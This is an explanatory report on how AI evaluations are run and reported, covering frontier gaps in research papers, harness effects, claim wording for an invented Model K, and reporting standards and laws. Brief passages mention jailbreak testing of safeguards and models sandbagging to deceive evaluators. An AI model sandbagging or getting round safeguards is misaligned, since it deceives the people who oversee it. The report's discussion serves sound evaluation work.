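| Stated in the paper (746 papers with an ECI score) | 3.52 |

The first three rows use the stated date where there is one. In the last row, which needs no assumed dates, the median is about a third of the headline figure, and at least a quarter of the papers had no gap.

Wrong dates could account for most of the difference. If a team ran its tests a year before publication, the 180-day rule dates them six months too late and compares the team's model with models that didn't exist yet. At 12.5 points a year, six months of frontier progress adds about 6 points to the gap, and the two medians differ by 6.9. 180 days is roughly the typical time between submission and publication, but researchers run their tests before they submit. That may make it too short for many journal papers, but it could be too long for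 preprints, which appear soon after the work is finished.

The other possibility is that papers with a stated date differ from the rest. Gringras and Salahshoor found a date in 28% of medical papers and 5% of coding papers. They also cite an audit of 159 papers in leading medical journals, about half of which gave a date. Researchers who record such details may also take more care to test a recent model. The available full texts also came disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, and the gap has tended to grow since.

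Applying the 180-day rule to the same 746 papers, as if their dates were unknown, would help separate these explanations. A median near 10 would mean the rule inflates the gap, while one near 3.5 would mean these papers really had tested models closer to the frontier.

The main analysis also treats papers that mention only "ChatGPT" as having tested GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, even if they were published in 2025 or 2026, when ChatGPT used newer models. Interpreting the name by publication date lowers the median to 9.01.

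The direction of the result is well supported, since the median gap stays positive under every assumption about dates and on two other capability scales. The size of the gap is uncertain, as the typical paper tested a model between 3.5 and 15 points behind the best one available, and 10.45 is one estimate within that range.

Gringras and Salahshoor note that even a large gap doesn't make a finding false. They did not rerun any of the studies with newer models, which might fail in the same way. They had expected papers with negative conclusions to be further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, but found no clear difference (−0.29 points, 95% confidence interval −0.79 to 0.20). Their data therefore don't support the idea that pessimistic findings about AI come mainly from researchers using older models.

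### How many abstracts make class-level claims

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) state their conclusion about AI or language models in general. DeepSeek labelled about 42% of abstracts this way. When checked against two people's labels for 231 papers, it missed about a quarter of these general claims and wrongly flagged about one in twenty of the other abstracts. If the true share is s, a classifier with these error rates flags 0.76s + 0.05(1 − s) of the abstracts. Setting this equal to 0.42 gives s ≈ 0.52, close to the published estimate, which uses a more detailed version of the same correction.

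The estimate also depends on which coder's judgement is the standard. It is 50.2% using only one coder's labels and 58.6% using only the other's. The increase over time doesn't seem to come from the classifier, because it also appears in the human labels. The coders marked 42.4% of the sampled papers from 2022 to 2024 as making class-level claims, and 59.9% of those from 2025 and 2026.

A class-level claim can be justified. The count includes conclusions based on a broad set of leading models as well as those based on a single weak model, so 52.5% is not the share of abstracts with unjustified claims.

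A stricter count comes closer to identifying the worst cases. It includes only papers that tested models at least 12 points behind the frontier, fell short on elicitation or on reporting it, and made a class-level claim without comparing the model with people. In medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning, 8.9% of papers met all three conditions. The share rises to 36.8% if either a class-level claim or a missing human comparison is enough to meet the third condition. Both figures use the 180-day rule, so errors in the dates affect them too.

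### Judging the evidence paper by paper

Evertz and colleagues checked whether researchers had enough evidence to generalise. Fifteen reviewers examined 72 papers on language models and security that eight leading conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers read each paper independently and then discussed their disagreements.

They found that 34 papers (47.2%) generalised from particular models without enough evidence, for instance from a small open model to a large commercial one. The problem affected 14 papers throughout and another 19 in part, and was likely present in one more. Only five of the 34 discussed it.

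In their secret-key experiment, the leakier GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot revealed the key in 16.1% of attempts, while three GPT-4o snapshots revealed it in 0.1% to 1.0%. A researcher who tested only that GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot and reported the result for "LLMs" would have overstated GPT-4o's leak rate at least fifteenfold.

Such claims were often hard to check. Evertz and colleagues found that 53 of the 72 papers gave too little detail to identify the model and reproduce the result, and another nine partly had the same problem. None of these 62 papers acknowledged this.

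These judgements are partly subjective. Before discussion, agreement between reviewers averaged 0.55 across the nine problems they looked for, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so another team might count somewhat more or fewer than 34. The papers are all about security and predate many current models, so the percentages may not apply to research on agents today.

### What agent benchmark papers disclose

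Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, found two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for what appeared to be the same model. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell whether the scores were comparable.

They then audited eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older, static ones. They scored each paper in five fields, giving 0 for missing disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 1 for full. The table shows the averages.

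| Field | What a paper should disclose | Agent papers | Static papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | version, prompt, tools, stopping rule and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Inference settings | model, sampling, number of attempts and date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | number of failures of each type | 0.31 | 0.62 |
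| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

No agent paper reported the cost of its runs in the required form. None got full marks for the harness, because none gave a fixed identifier for the exact software environment. Several gave a tag instead, which can later point to different software, as a model alias can.

Removing the harness field from Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scores would slightly lower the average for agent papers, to 0.36, which contradicts their claim that the field lowers the average. Their text also gives all eight agent papers 0.5 for benchmark identity, but their table gives one of them, AgentBench, full marks. The average of 0.56 for that field matches the table.

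In this pilot study, one person scored twelve well-known papers once. Moghadasi and Ghaderi think a second auditor might change two or three scores. That would barely affect the averages, but twelve hand-picked papers can't represent the field. The audit also doesn't measure overclaiming, since a paper can disclose little and still word its conclusions carefully. The original SWE-bench paper scored only 0.20, partly because it got zero for the harness even though its models didn't run as agents.

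### When a general claim is justified

Researchers can reasonably generalize beyond the snapshot they tested. If findings applied only to that snapshot, most would be of little use once the provider withdrew it. The evidence researchers need depends on the kind of general claim they make.

The easiest claim to support is that some AI system can do a task. Michaelov and colleagues accept a single success as proof of this, even from a closed model. It is hardest to support the claim that AI can't do a task, because that claim covers every version in every configuration.

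A claim about most current models falls between these extremes and needs a sample. Suppose researchers could draw n models at random from all those in use, and every one failed in the same way. They could then be 95% confident that the share of models without the failure was at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If every model in a random sample fails a task, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of all models that would succeed is 95% for a sample of one, 26% for ten and 14% for twenty. One failure is therefore almost no evidence about other models, while twenty would support a claim that the large majority would fail.

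The models tested in real studies support general claims less well than random samples would, because researchers choose models by price, access and fame. Five versions from one developer may share training data and methods, so they provide less evidence than five unrelated models. Evertz and colleagues recommend limiting claims to the models tested unless the set is diverse and representative and the researchers acknowledge its limits. To support a claim that models fail at a task, researchers should include the strongest versions available and make a serious attempt to elicit the capability from each. Otherwise all the failures might share a simple cause, such as a poor harness.

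The researchers should also report how much the result varied between models, because the same data can support one general claim and contradict another. Starace's GAIA results, for example, support a general warning about comparing scores across harnesses, but not a general recommendation for either planning harness, because which one did better depended on the model.

A finding can apply to untested models when its cause is known. Evertz and colleagues describe a security flaw in which the faulty line lies beyond the first 512 tokens of the code. If a model receives only those tokens, its input doesn't include the faulty line, regardless of who trained the model. About half of the vulnerable functions in three common collections of flawed code are longer than 512 tokens, so this limit could affect many results.

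Because the cause is known, it is clear that the claim doesn't apply to a model with a larger context window, or to an agent that can open the file and read further. A researcher who had seen only a low score couldn't know this.

Most proposed causes are less obvious than a missing line of code and need testing:

1. Change the suspected cause while keeping the rest of the configuration fixed, and check that the result changes as predicted.
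2. Repeat the test on models from other families, since the same failure can have different causes.
3. Confirm that the cause is present in every version the claim is meant to cover.

Michaelov and colleagues point out that a closed commercial system may combine a language model with hidden prompts, filters and web search, so outside researchers often can't tell which of them produced a result. With downloadable weights, researchers can run the model by itself and examine its internal activity. To trace a behaviour back to training, they may also need the training data, checkpoints from different stages of training, or several models trained the same way from different random starting points.

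Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use open-weight models where they can. This may conflict with testing the most capable models, which are often closed. Researchers could do both by establishing what causes a behavior in open models, then checking whether the strongest closed models show the pattern that cause predicts. A match would make the general claim more credible, though it wouldn't prove that the behavior has the same cause in the closed models.

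Claims about future models also require a reason to expect the cause of a result to last. The 512-token limit, for example, did not last. Of the 15 papers on detecting security flaws that Evertz and colleagues reviewed, eight used at least one model with a limit of 512 tokens or fewer, and eight used at least one that could read more than 2,048 tokens.

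## Wording a claim to fit the test

A claim is easier to keep within the evidence if the evaluator words it before seeing the score. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out what government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union consider good practice. It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they run a test, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards. It also recommends a strict form of preregistration, in which evaluators approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start work with the model. An evaluator who has already written "the model solved __ of 80 tasks in this harness" will find it harder to present the result as a finding about AI in general. The guidance formally excludes agentic evaluations, but NAAIMES says its practices also apply to many of them.

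### Three kinds of claim

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI sorts claims into three kinds, each of which needs a different test: what a model can do under strong elicitation, how it compares with other models, and how well its safeguards hold up.

For a capability claim, the evaluator uses the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have, and explains why that set-up fairly represents such a user's. Tuning the set-up uses up tasks. NAAIMES suggests two to five tasks for exploration and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On an 80-task agentic test, the final score would come from 16 to 24 tasks, and a score of 50% on 24 tasks has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Tuning on tasks from another source may be better. The score isn't an estimate of what an ordinary user will get, or a fair basis for ranking the model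 against others that had less work put into their set-ups.

A controlled comparison keeps the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. The models can share one harness, or the evaluator can choose a small set of standard harnesses in advance. NAAIMES also wants scoring to be the same for every model, but lets the degree of standardisation in prompts and settings depend on the purpose of the test. If each model gets its own optimised harness, OpenAI wants the report to call the result a comparison of systems. A controlled comparison doesn't show how high either model could score in a better set-up, or whether the models would rank the same in another harness.

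A difference between two models' scores can also be noise. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, gives the hypothetical example of two models that answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for the lower score runs from 74% to 89%, so there may be no statistical reason to think the other model is better. Even if both models answered the same questions, and the second got everything right that the first did plus four more, the difference would not be statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.125 on an exact test).

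To support a claim about safeguards, testers need to use the strongest attack that the assumed adversary could mount within a defined budget. UK AISI's testers used Codex to build a harness that inserted their jailbreak into the conversation with GPT-5.5 and kept it there from turn to turn. Testers who try only simple prompts can claim only that the safeguards resist simple prompts. OpenAI warns, however, that too large a budget can exaggerate the danger. A jailbreak's success or failure doesn't show whether the model could finish the harmful task, so testers need a capability test for that.

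The playbook does not try to settle how to test claims about a model's tendencies, such as whether it deceives users. OpenAI thinks researchers first need to better understand how harnesses affect those tests.

OpenAI, which wrote this advice, develops models that outside evaluators test. It asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, which doesn't obviously flatter its models, since a better harness makes a model look more dangerous in a test of dangerous abilities. But the playbook also suggests Codex, which is open source, as a shared harness for comparing coding agents. That suggestion deserves more suspicion because, according to METR (2026), OpenAI explicitly optimised Codex for its own models. Zhu and colleagues argue that running a competitor's model in such a product measures how well the model works with software designed for another.

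### Shared and tuned harnesses

Zhu and colleagues compare a neutral shared harness to a wind tunnel. A wind tunnel fixes the density, temperature and speed of the air so that engineers can attribute differences to the shape of the wing, even though it doesn't reproduce real flight. Zhu and colleagues would standardise how the harness calls the model, stores the history and reads tool calls, and how the test environment resets between runs. Each benchmark would keep its own tasks, tools and subject matter, and companies could still build products however they liked.

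Zhang and colleagues consider a single shared harness a valid design, but object that any such harness includes choices that favor some models over others. They cite figures from the vendor Morph in which adding one search tool, worth about 2 points, reversed the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. They instead propose a factorial design, in which evaluators run every model in every harness and report how much each factor matters and how often the ranking changes. They want evaluators to disclose the harness, but don't ask everyone to use the same one.

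As a compromise, METR mostly uses two general harnesses, neither optimised for a particular developer's models. One is the ReAct loop. In the other, Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions before each step, and other copies rate them. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and its preliminary results suggest that each model did better in the harness METR used for it. METR therefore tunes its time horizon measurements a little to each model, but uses few enough harnesses for readers to keep track of. When METR expanded its tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and evaluated models again in the new set-up, which OpenAI cites as good practice.

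Sceptics ask why METR doesn't rely on Claude Code and Codex, given how much work has gone into making them good at software engineering. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues more broadly for testing applications, because people encounter AI through applications rather than bare models. If much of coding agents' current ability comes from product improvements, a test in a plain harness will miss that part.

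In its own trials, METR found no significant gain from either product. It suggests, plausibly, that this is because people mostly use these products interactively and often check on the work, whereas METR's tasks run with nobody present. In Codex, for example, GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although no user was there to respond. The products might do much better with their intended users, so the trials are only limited evidence of how useful they are.

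The trials also covered only a few models. Zhang and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified scores for Grok 4 of 58.6% in SWE-agent and 72% to 75% in a harness from its developer, xAI. Someone choosing a product could reasonably use the higher figure, but comparing it with a rival's SWE-agent score would credit the model with the work of xAI's harness engineers. An evaluator who can afford it can run each model in both a shared harness and its developer's own, then report the two comparisons separately.

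### One result and five statements

Suppose an evaluator tests the August snapshot of Model K on 80 hacking tasks. In each, the agent has to break into a simulated system and retrieve a file. It has a command line, one attempt per task and 5 million tokens, and the provider has switched off its filter. The agent appears to solve 26 tasks, but the transcripts show that in two of them it read the answer in a leftover set-up script, so the corrected total is 24. It solved none of the 12 tasks that involve working through several machines in turn. These figures are invented.

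A score for one configuration needs little beyond these records and the transcript review:

> "With the provider's filter off, the August snapshot of Model K solved 24 of 80 tasks (30%) in version 2.1 of our harness, with one attempt of up to 5 million tokens per task."

If the 80 tasks are a fair sample of a larger set, the evaluator can add a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 41% for that set. Without an explanation of how the tasks were chosen, the interval has no clear meaning.

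The same runs support a lower bound on the version's capability. The evaluator should also check whether the token budget limited the agent's score. In these runs, the agent had solved 19 tasks by 2.5 million tokens and 24 by the token limit.

> "The August snapshot of Model K can solve at least 24 of these 80 tasks. It was still solving new ones near the end of its token budget, so a larger budget would probably raise the score."

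"At least 30% of hacking tasks" would be too strong a claim. Even for similar tasks, the data are compatible with a rate of 21% in this configuration, and they don't measure performance on unfamiliar kinds of attack.

To compare K with another model, the evaluator needs new runs. The developer of Model L published a score of 55% on the same tasks, but used its own harness and a larger budget. When the evaluator runs L in the set-up used for K, L solves 36 tasks, including 17 that K failed. K solves five that L failed. An exact test on those 22 tasks gives p = 0.017.

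> "In version 2.1 of our harness, with 5 million tokens per task, Model L solved 36 of 80 tasks and Model K solved 24, a difference of 15 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 26)."

Before writing that L is better at these tasks in general, the evaluator should repeat the comparison in at least one other harness that suits both models. If the scores had been nearly equal, "K and L are equally capable" would also have been wrong. With this many tasks and this much disagreement between the models, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 16 points, and would often miss smaller ones. A sentence for that null result could read:

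> "We found no clear difference between K and L. A test of this size would often miss a difference of less than 16 points."

The evaluator may also want to say that K can't carry out attacks across several machines. Twelve failures in one modest configuration are poor evidence for that. The evaluator first has a specialist complete all 12 tasks to show they are solvable, and checks the transcripts for refusals and broken tools. A colleague then tunes a harness on other multi-machine tasks. With that harness, K makes ten attempts at each of the 12 tasks, using up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and all 120 attempts fail.

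If the attempts are independent, the evaluator can be 95% confident from these results that K's average success rate over these 12 tasks in the tuned configuration is below 2.5%. For any single task, though, ten failures rule out only rates above 26%, and a much lower rate would be enough for an attacker who can retry. The 12 tasks are also a small sample of possible attacks. If K would fail every attempt at some attacks of this kind and succeed at others, it could still succeed at as many as 22% of them.

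> "The August snapshot of Model K failed all 120 attempts at 12 multi-machine attacks that a specialist had completed. We tuned the harness on similar tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, but did not fine-tune the model. We found no evidence that K can carry out these attacks. Our tests do not rule out success with other harnesses, larger budgets or fine-tuning."

A reader may still conclude that K probably can't do these tasks even when a skilled user runs it. That is a reasonable judgement from the evidence, and the report can include it as long as it is labelled as a judgement.

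Claims about future versions need evidence of how fast the models are changing. Three successive versions that all score zero show no trend. Suppose instead that each of the 12 attacks has nine steps, and that the last three versions of K, released six months apart, completed an average of two, three and four steps in the same configuration. At that pace, the next version would average five. If the pace doubled, it would average six.

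Six steps out of nine may sound safely short of a complete attack, but an average can hide complete runs. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed a similar share of the steps in The Last Ones on average, yet it finished the attack in three of ten attempts. The evaluator therefore can't promise that the next version of K will fail:

> "If recent progress continues, we expect a version released by February 2027 to complete about five of the nine steps on average. If progress is faster, that version could complete the whole attack, so our null result should not replace a test of it."

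METR similarly qualified its six-month forecast from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, judging that further development would pose low risk "if trends hold". METR could defend a stronger conclusion than Model K's evaluator could because it believed that even its worst-case projection was well below the dangerous level.

### When a claim expires

A change to the model or harness doesn't affect every claim the same way. The August snapshot will always have solved those 24 tasks, but a new jailbreak can quickly make a claim about its safeguards outdated.

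| Claim | What remains true | When to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Score for one configuration | the record of what happened | before applying it to a product whose model, harness or filter has changed |
| Lower bound for a version | the ability of those weights, if the successes were valid | when using the result for new weights |
| Comparison of two models | the difference in the tested set-up | when either model, the harness or the budget changes |
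| Failure to find a capability | the list of methods that failed | when a better harness, a larger budget or new weights become available |
| Robustness of safeguards | the list of attacks that failed | when the provider changes a safeguard or someone finds a new attack |
| Forecast for later versions | nothing beyond its stated period | on the expiry date, or earlier if an assumption fails |

Evaluators can therefore find a null result out of date even though the weights are unchanged. Waiting for "a better harness" is too vague to act on, so the evaluator of Model K could use the 68 easier tasks as an alarm:

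> "Do not rely on this null result after 28 February 2027, or for any weights other than the August snapshot. Retest earlier if a new harness raises K's score on the other 68 tasks by 10 percentage points or more."

Such a condition works only if harnesses and tasks have version numbers. Zhu and colleagues propose labelling every score with the version of the evaluation framework that produced it and not comparing scores directly across versions. They point out that MLPerf, a set of tests for computer hardware, already handles updates this way.

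A test that uses the live web can change without anyone editing it. In BrowseComp, agents search the live web, and researchers who saved fixed copies of the pages found that a substantial portion of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible. Any claim based on live pages should include the date of each run, and an old score may not be a fair baseline for a new model.

### Using narrow claims in decisions

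A company deciding whether to release Model K might find such narrow wording frustrating. Its customers will use untested harnesses on tasks outside the set of 80, and it still has to say yes or no. "Model K is not a serious hacking threat" would answer the question in a way that "Model K solved 24 tasks in version 2.1 of our harness" does not.

The broader sentence helps only if it is true, and results often carry over badly to other kinds of tasks. One of METR's researchers reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon in software might then have a horizon of only one to three minutes in visual computer use. The same researcher warns that a 50% horizon of two hours doesn't mean people can hand over every shorter task, since some work is worth automating only if the success rate is at least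 98%. A manager who read "AI can do two-hour tasks" could make a bad decision for either reason.

The objection is sound when the evaluator chose the test for convenience. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) passes on advice from INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation, to first establish what decision the work will inform and which results would change the next step. If no score on the 80 tasks would affect the release of Model K, the company needs a different test, and wording the claim more broadly won't fix the problem. A small first round of testing can show whether a more thorough one is worthwhile.

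Some gap between the test and the decision will remain, and a safety margin is one way to deal with it. Suppose the company restricts access to any model that might solve half of these tasks. In its earlier evaluations, better harnesses had raised scores like K's by as much as 12 points.

| | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 30% | 24 of 80 tasks |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 41% | uncertainty from the choice of tasks |
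| Allowance for better harnesses | 12 points | the company's judgement, based on past gains |
| Planning figure | 53% | 41% plus 12 points |
| Level at which the company restricts access | 50% | company policy |

Based on these figures, the company would restrict access. If it had added the 12 points to the measured 30% instead, it would have reached 42% and released the model without restrictions. Using both the top of the interval and the largest past gain is deliberately cautious, and the company may have good reasons to be less cautious. That choice depends on how bad a mistake would be in each direction, so it can't be settled by further calculation.

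The measurement and the margin should stay apart in the report:

> "We measured a success rate of 30% (95% interval 21% to 41%). For the release decision we assumed 53%, which allows for sampling error and for a gain of 12 points from better harnesses. The 12 points are our judgement and no test of Model K produced them."

If the company wrote only that K solves "up to 53%" of the tasks, later readers would probably mistake the figure for a test result, and the next evaluator might add a second margin to it. If the company lists the measurement and the margin separately, a regulator who thinks a 12-point margin is too small can use 20 points instead without rerunning the tests.

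## What reporting standards and laws require

Readers can check claims like those about Model K only if the report gives the conditions behind each score. Several groups have published voluntary lists of what an evaluation report should contain. Laws in the European Union, California and New York bind some developers but go into much less detail about individual tests.

### Five lists of what to report

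Gringras and Salahshoor wrote VERSIO-AI v1.2 for research papers that test a named model on an applied task. Its 13 items cover the model and how the researchers accessed it, its tier and any comparison, its settings, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence. The "Core 3" items are the provider's exact identifier for the model, whether reasoning was on, and the "capability frame", which is the kind of system the paper's conclusions are about. A paper that tests gpt-5.4-mini fails the capability frame item if its conclusions are about frontier models, but passes if they are about models in everyday deployment.

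Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that journals reject any paper that lacks one of the Core 3 before sending it to reviewers. The specification for VERSIO-AI has a different rejection rule, based on the model version and the date of the evaluation, and the authors have not yet reconciled the two. Neither rule is strict enough for evaluations of agents, because a paper could satisfy both without mentioning its harness or token budget.

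OpenAI's playbook lists six things that an outside evaluator's report should describe: the claim, the task content, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. The budget entry is the most detailed, covering turns, tokens, retries, elapsed time, cost and, where applicable, the expected cost per success. But the whole list is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", so a report could leave out a lot and still conform.

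The five-field schema that Moghadasi and Ghaderi used to audit benchmark papers also works as a checklist, and it is more exact about software than the other lists. Full marks require the harness's version or commit and a digest of the software environment. A digest is a code computed from the files, so it can't later refer to different ones. A paper that mentions only "greedy decoding" (always picking the most likely next token) gets half marks for its inference settings, because readers still don't know the token limit or how the researchers combined repeated attempts.

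Two other proposals focus on what surrounds the model. Zhang and colleagues want every submission to an agent benchmark to include a Harness Card with seven parts: execution limits, tools, context handling, scheduling and retries, logging, checks on the output, and permissions. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* proposes a template with four headings (identity, policy, budget and trace). It applies the template to public reports that AI systems had solved open mathematical problems, and finds that the reports lack information needed to separate the model's contribution from that of its tools and surroundings.

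McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to write *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which sets out 28 criteria for the reports that developers publish with new models. They limited the first version to benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, but they think many of the criteria also apply to fields such as cybersecurity. Each criterion has a minimum level and a level for full credit.

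At minimum, STREAM requires a report to state which model versions the evaluators tested, whether any was identical to the released version, and which had safeguards in place. The report must also label each evaluation with the version used, so a developer that followed STREAM could not have labelled o1's result tables simply "o1". If the evaluators didn't test the released version, full credit also requires an estimate of how its capabilities differ from those of the versions tested. A brief description in words is enough, because there is no established method for making this estimate.

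STREAM also has criteria for how developers interpret results. A report should state what evidence would have overturned its conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed in any notable way.

The table compares the five lists. A dash means that a list has no separate entry for the field.

| Field | VERSIO-AI | OpenAI's list | Audit schema | Harness Card | STREAM |
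|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model identifier and date | exact identifier; test dates | model, but no date | model and run date | — | each version tested and its relation to the release |
| Reasoning setting | on or off; effort | yes | — | — | — |
| Harness version | harness described | harness described | version or commit; environment digest | design of each part | harness, or how evaluators developed it |
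| Tools | tools and retrieval | yes | full inventory | list, formats and error handling | general description |
| Budget | thinking budget only | turns, tokens, time and cost | stopping rule, tokens, time and cost | step and task limits | — |
| Attempts | runs per item | attempts and retries | how attempts combine into a score | retry rules within a run | number of runs |
| Safeguards | — | yes | refusals, as a type of failure | permissions and human approval | active safeguards and attempts to bypass them |
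| Elicitation effort | prompting strategy | methods, and their fit to the claim | — | — | methods; effort spent on bypassing safeguards |
| Scoring rule | — | effect of confirmed validity problems | grader and its version | — | scoring method and checks on the grader |
| Released logs | — | — | failure counts only | which logs exist | one example task and response |

An evaluator of agents could start from OpenAI's list, then add the run date and environment digest from the audit schema and, from STREAM, the tested model's relation to the released model. The gap in the last row would remain, since none of the five requires full transcripts. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) proposes publishing the record of every run together with the rules used to turn those records into a score.

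Dates also need to be unambiguous. STREAM's sample text mixes day-first and month-first dates (15/12/2024 and 1/20/2025), so a reader can't tell whether a third, 1/11/2024, is in January or November.

### Government guidance

US federal guidance on benchmark evaluations is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, and it applies to both language models and agents. It covers, in order, setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

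CAISI took comments until 31 March, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points it to research on the reliability of AI agents. NAAIMES refers readers to AI 800-2, among other documents, on harness design and isolated test environments in agentic evaluations. A separate publication, AI 800-3, covers statistical models for benchmark results, and NIST's *New Report* presents it as a way to make evaluations more statistically valid.

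### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to document their adversarial testing. The act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

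The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is more specific about elicitation than the act. Companies that sign it commit to matching the elicitation that realistic misusers could achieve, matching the harness and tools that the companies expect people to use with the model, and minimising the risk that the model deceives evaluators, for example by sandbagging.

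Signatories send a model report to the EU's AI Office by the time they place the model on the market. It describes how they ran and scored each evaluation, how they elicited the model's capabilities, and how scores compare across versions and settings. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, though the public may see only a summary of the report.

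The code allows some reliance on tests of a similar model. A signatory that would otherwise be expected to get an independent outside evaluation can skip it if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. It must also have no known differences in design, capabilities or safeguards that the signatory could reasonably expect to increase the risk. Lightweight benchmarks may be too imprecise to establish the first condition. On a test of 200 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so an improvement of several points could go unnoticed.

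California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

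SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report, but it sets no threshold for substantial modification. It also doesn't require them to name the checkpoint, harness or budget behind each result. A developer could therefore comply with a summary that left readers unable to tell which version it had tested.

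New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, including the duty to report on substantially modified models.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | From when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | nobody by law; companies can choose to sign | published July 2025 |
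| California's SB 53 | developers of models above 10^26 training operations, with extra duties for large companies | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | large developers of frontier models | 1 January 2027 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | nobody | draft released January 2026 |
| The five lists compared above | nobody, unless a journal, funder or contract requires one | not applicable |

These laws put duties on developers, so they don't require a university team that tests someone else's model and publishes a score to describe the model's configuration.

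### A complete entry for one evaluation

The evaluator of Model K could report its first test as follows. All the details are invented. The last column shows whether an outside evaluator can fill in the field when the weights are closed.

| Field | Entry | Can an outsider complete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | the August snapshot can solve at least 24 of these 80 hacking tasks | yes |
| Model identifier | model-k-2026-08-12, returned with every response | yes |
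| Proof that the weights stayed the same | none; the provider states that it made no changes | **no** |
| Relation to the released model | the provider states that customers receive the same weights | **no** |
| Dates of runs | 24 August to 2 September 2026 | yes |
| Serving | provider's own API; number of bits per weight and any hidden system prompt not disclosed | **no** |
| Reasoning setting | "high"; the provider does not disclose what this changes | **in part** |
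| Harness | version 2.1, with commit and environment digest; a full context window ends the run | yes |
| Tools | command line and Python; no internet access | yes |
| Budget | up to 5 million tokens per task, counting those read and written; 260 million used in total, at a cost of $470 | yes |
| Attempts | one run per task, one submission per run | yes |
| Safeguards | the provider states that its filter was off; refusal training remained; three refusals | **in part** |
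| Elicitation effort | two people spent five days tuning the harness on 12 separate tasks; no fine-tuning | yes |
| Scoring rule | script version 1.4 checks the retrieved file; a person reads every successful transcript | yes |
| Result | 24 of 80 (30%), 95% interval 21% to 41% | yes |
| Unsuccessful runs | 38 ran out of tokens, nine retrieved the wrong file, four stopped without an answer, three refused, two read the answer in a set-up script | yes |
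| Contamination | new, unpublished tasks; the training data are not available to check for close variants | **in part** |
| Signs of sandbagging | none in the visible messages; the provider withheld the full reasoning | **in part** |
| Logs | 60 transcripts published; 20 available to approved researchers | yes, if the access agreement allows it |

An evaluator should use "the provider states" for information that comes from the provider and "not disclosed" for information the provider didn't give, rather than leave the incomplete fields blank or guess. Readers can then see whose word they are relying on and where the evaluator asked but got no answer. METR made a similar distinction when it reported OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

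The provider could complete most of these fields in a signed statement attached to the report. Outsiders would still find some fields hard to confirm, but any false statement would be on record.

### Whether anyone follows the standards

There is little evidence so far that these lists have changed practice, partly because they are new. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares three developers' reports with STREAM, but all three came out before STREAM did, so the comparison can only serve as a baseline for checking whether later reports follow the standard. Gringras and Salahshoor have opened VERSIO-AI to comments for 60 days and expect to revise it. They plan to repeat their audit of research papers in 2028.

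No reporting standard is widely adopted, and reporting has improved slowly at best. Gringras and Salahshoor found in their audit that the share of papers disclosing every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. The share that gave a test date showed no clear trend. They also cite the 2026 AI Index, which shows that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a measure of developers' openness, fell from 58 to 40.

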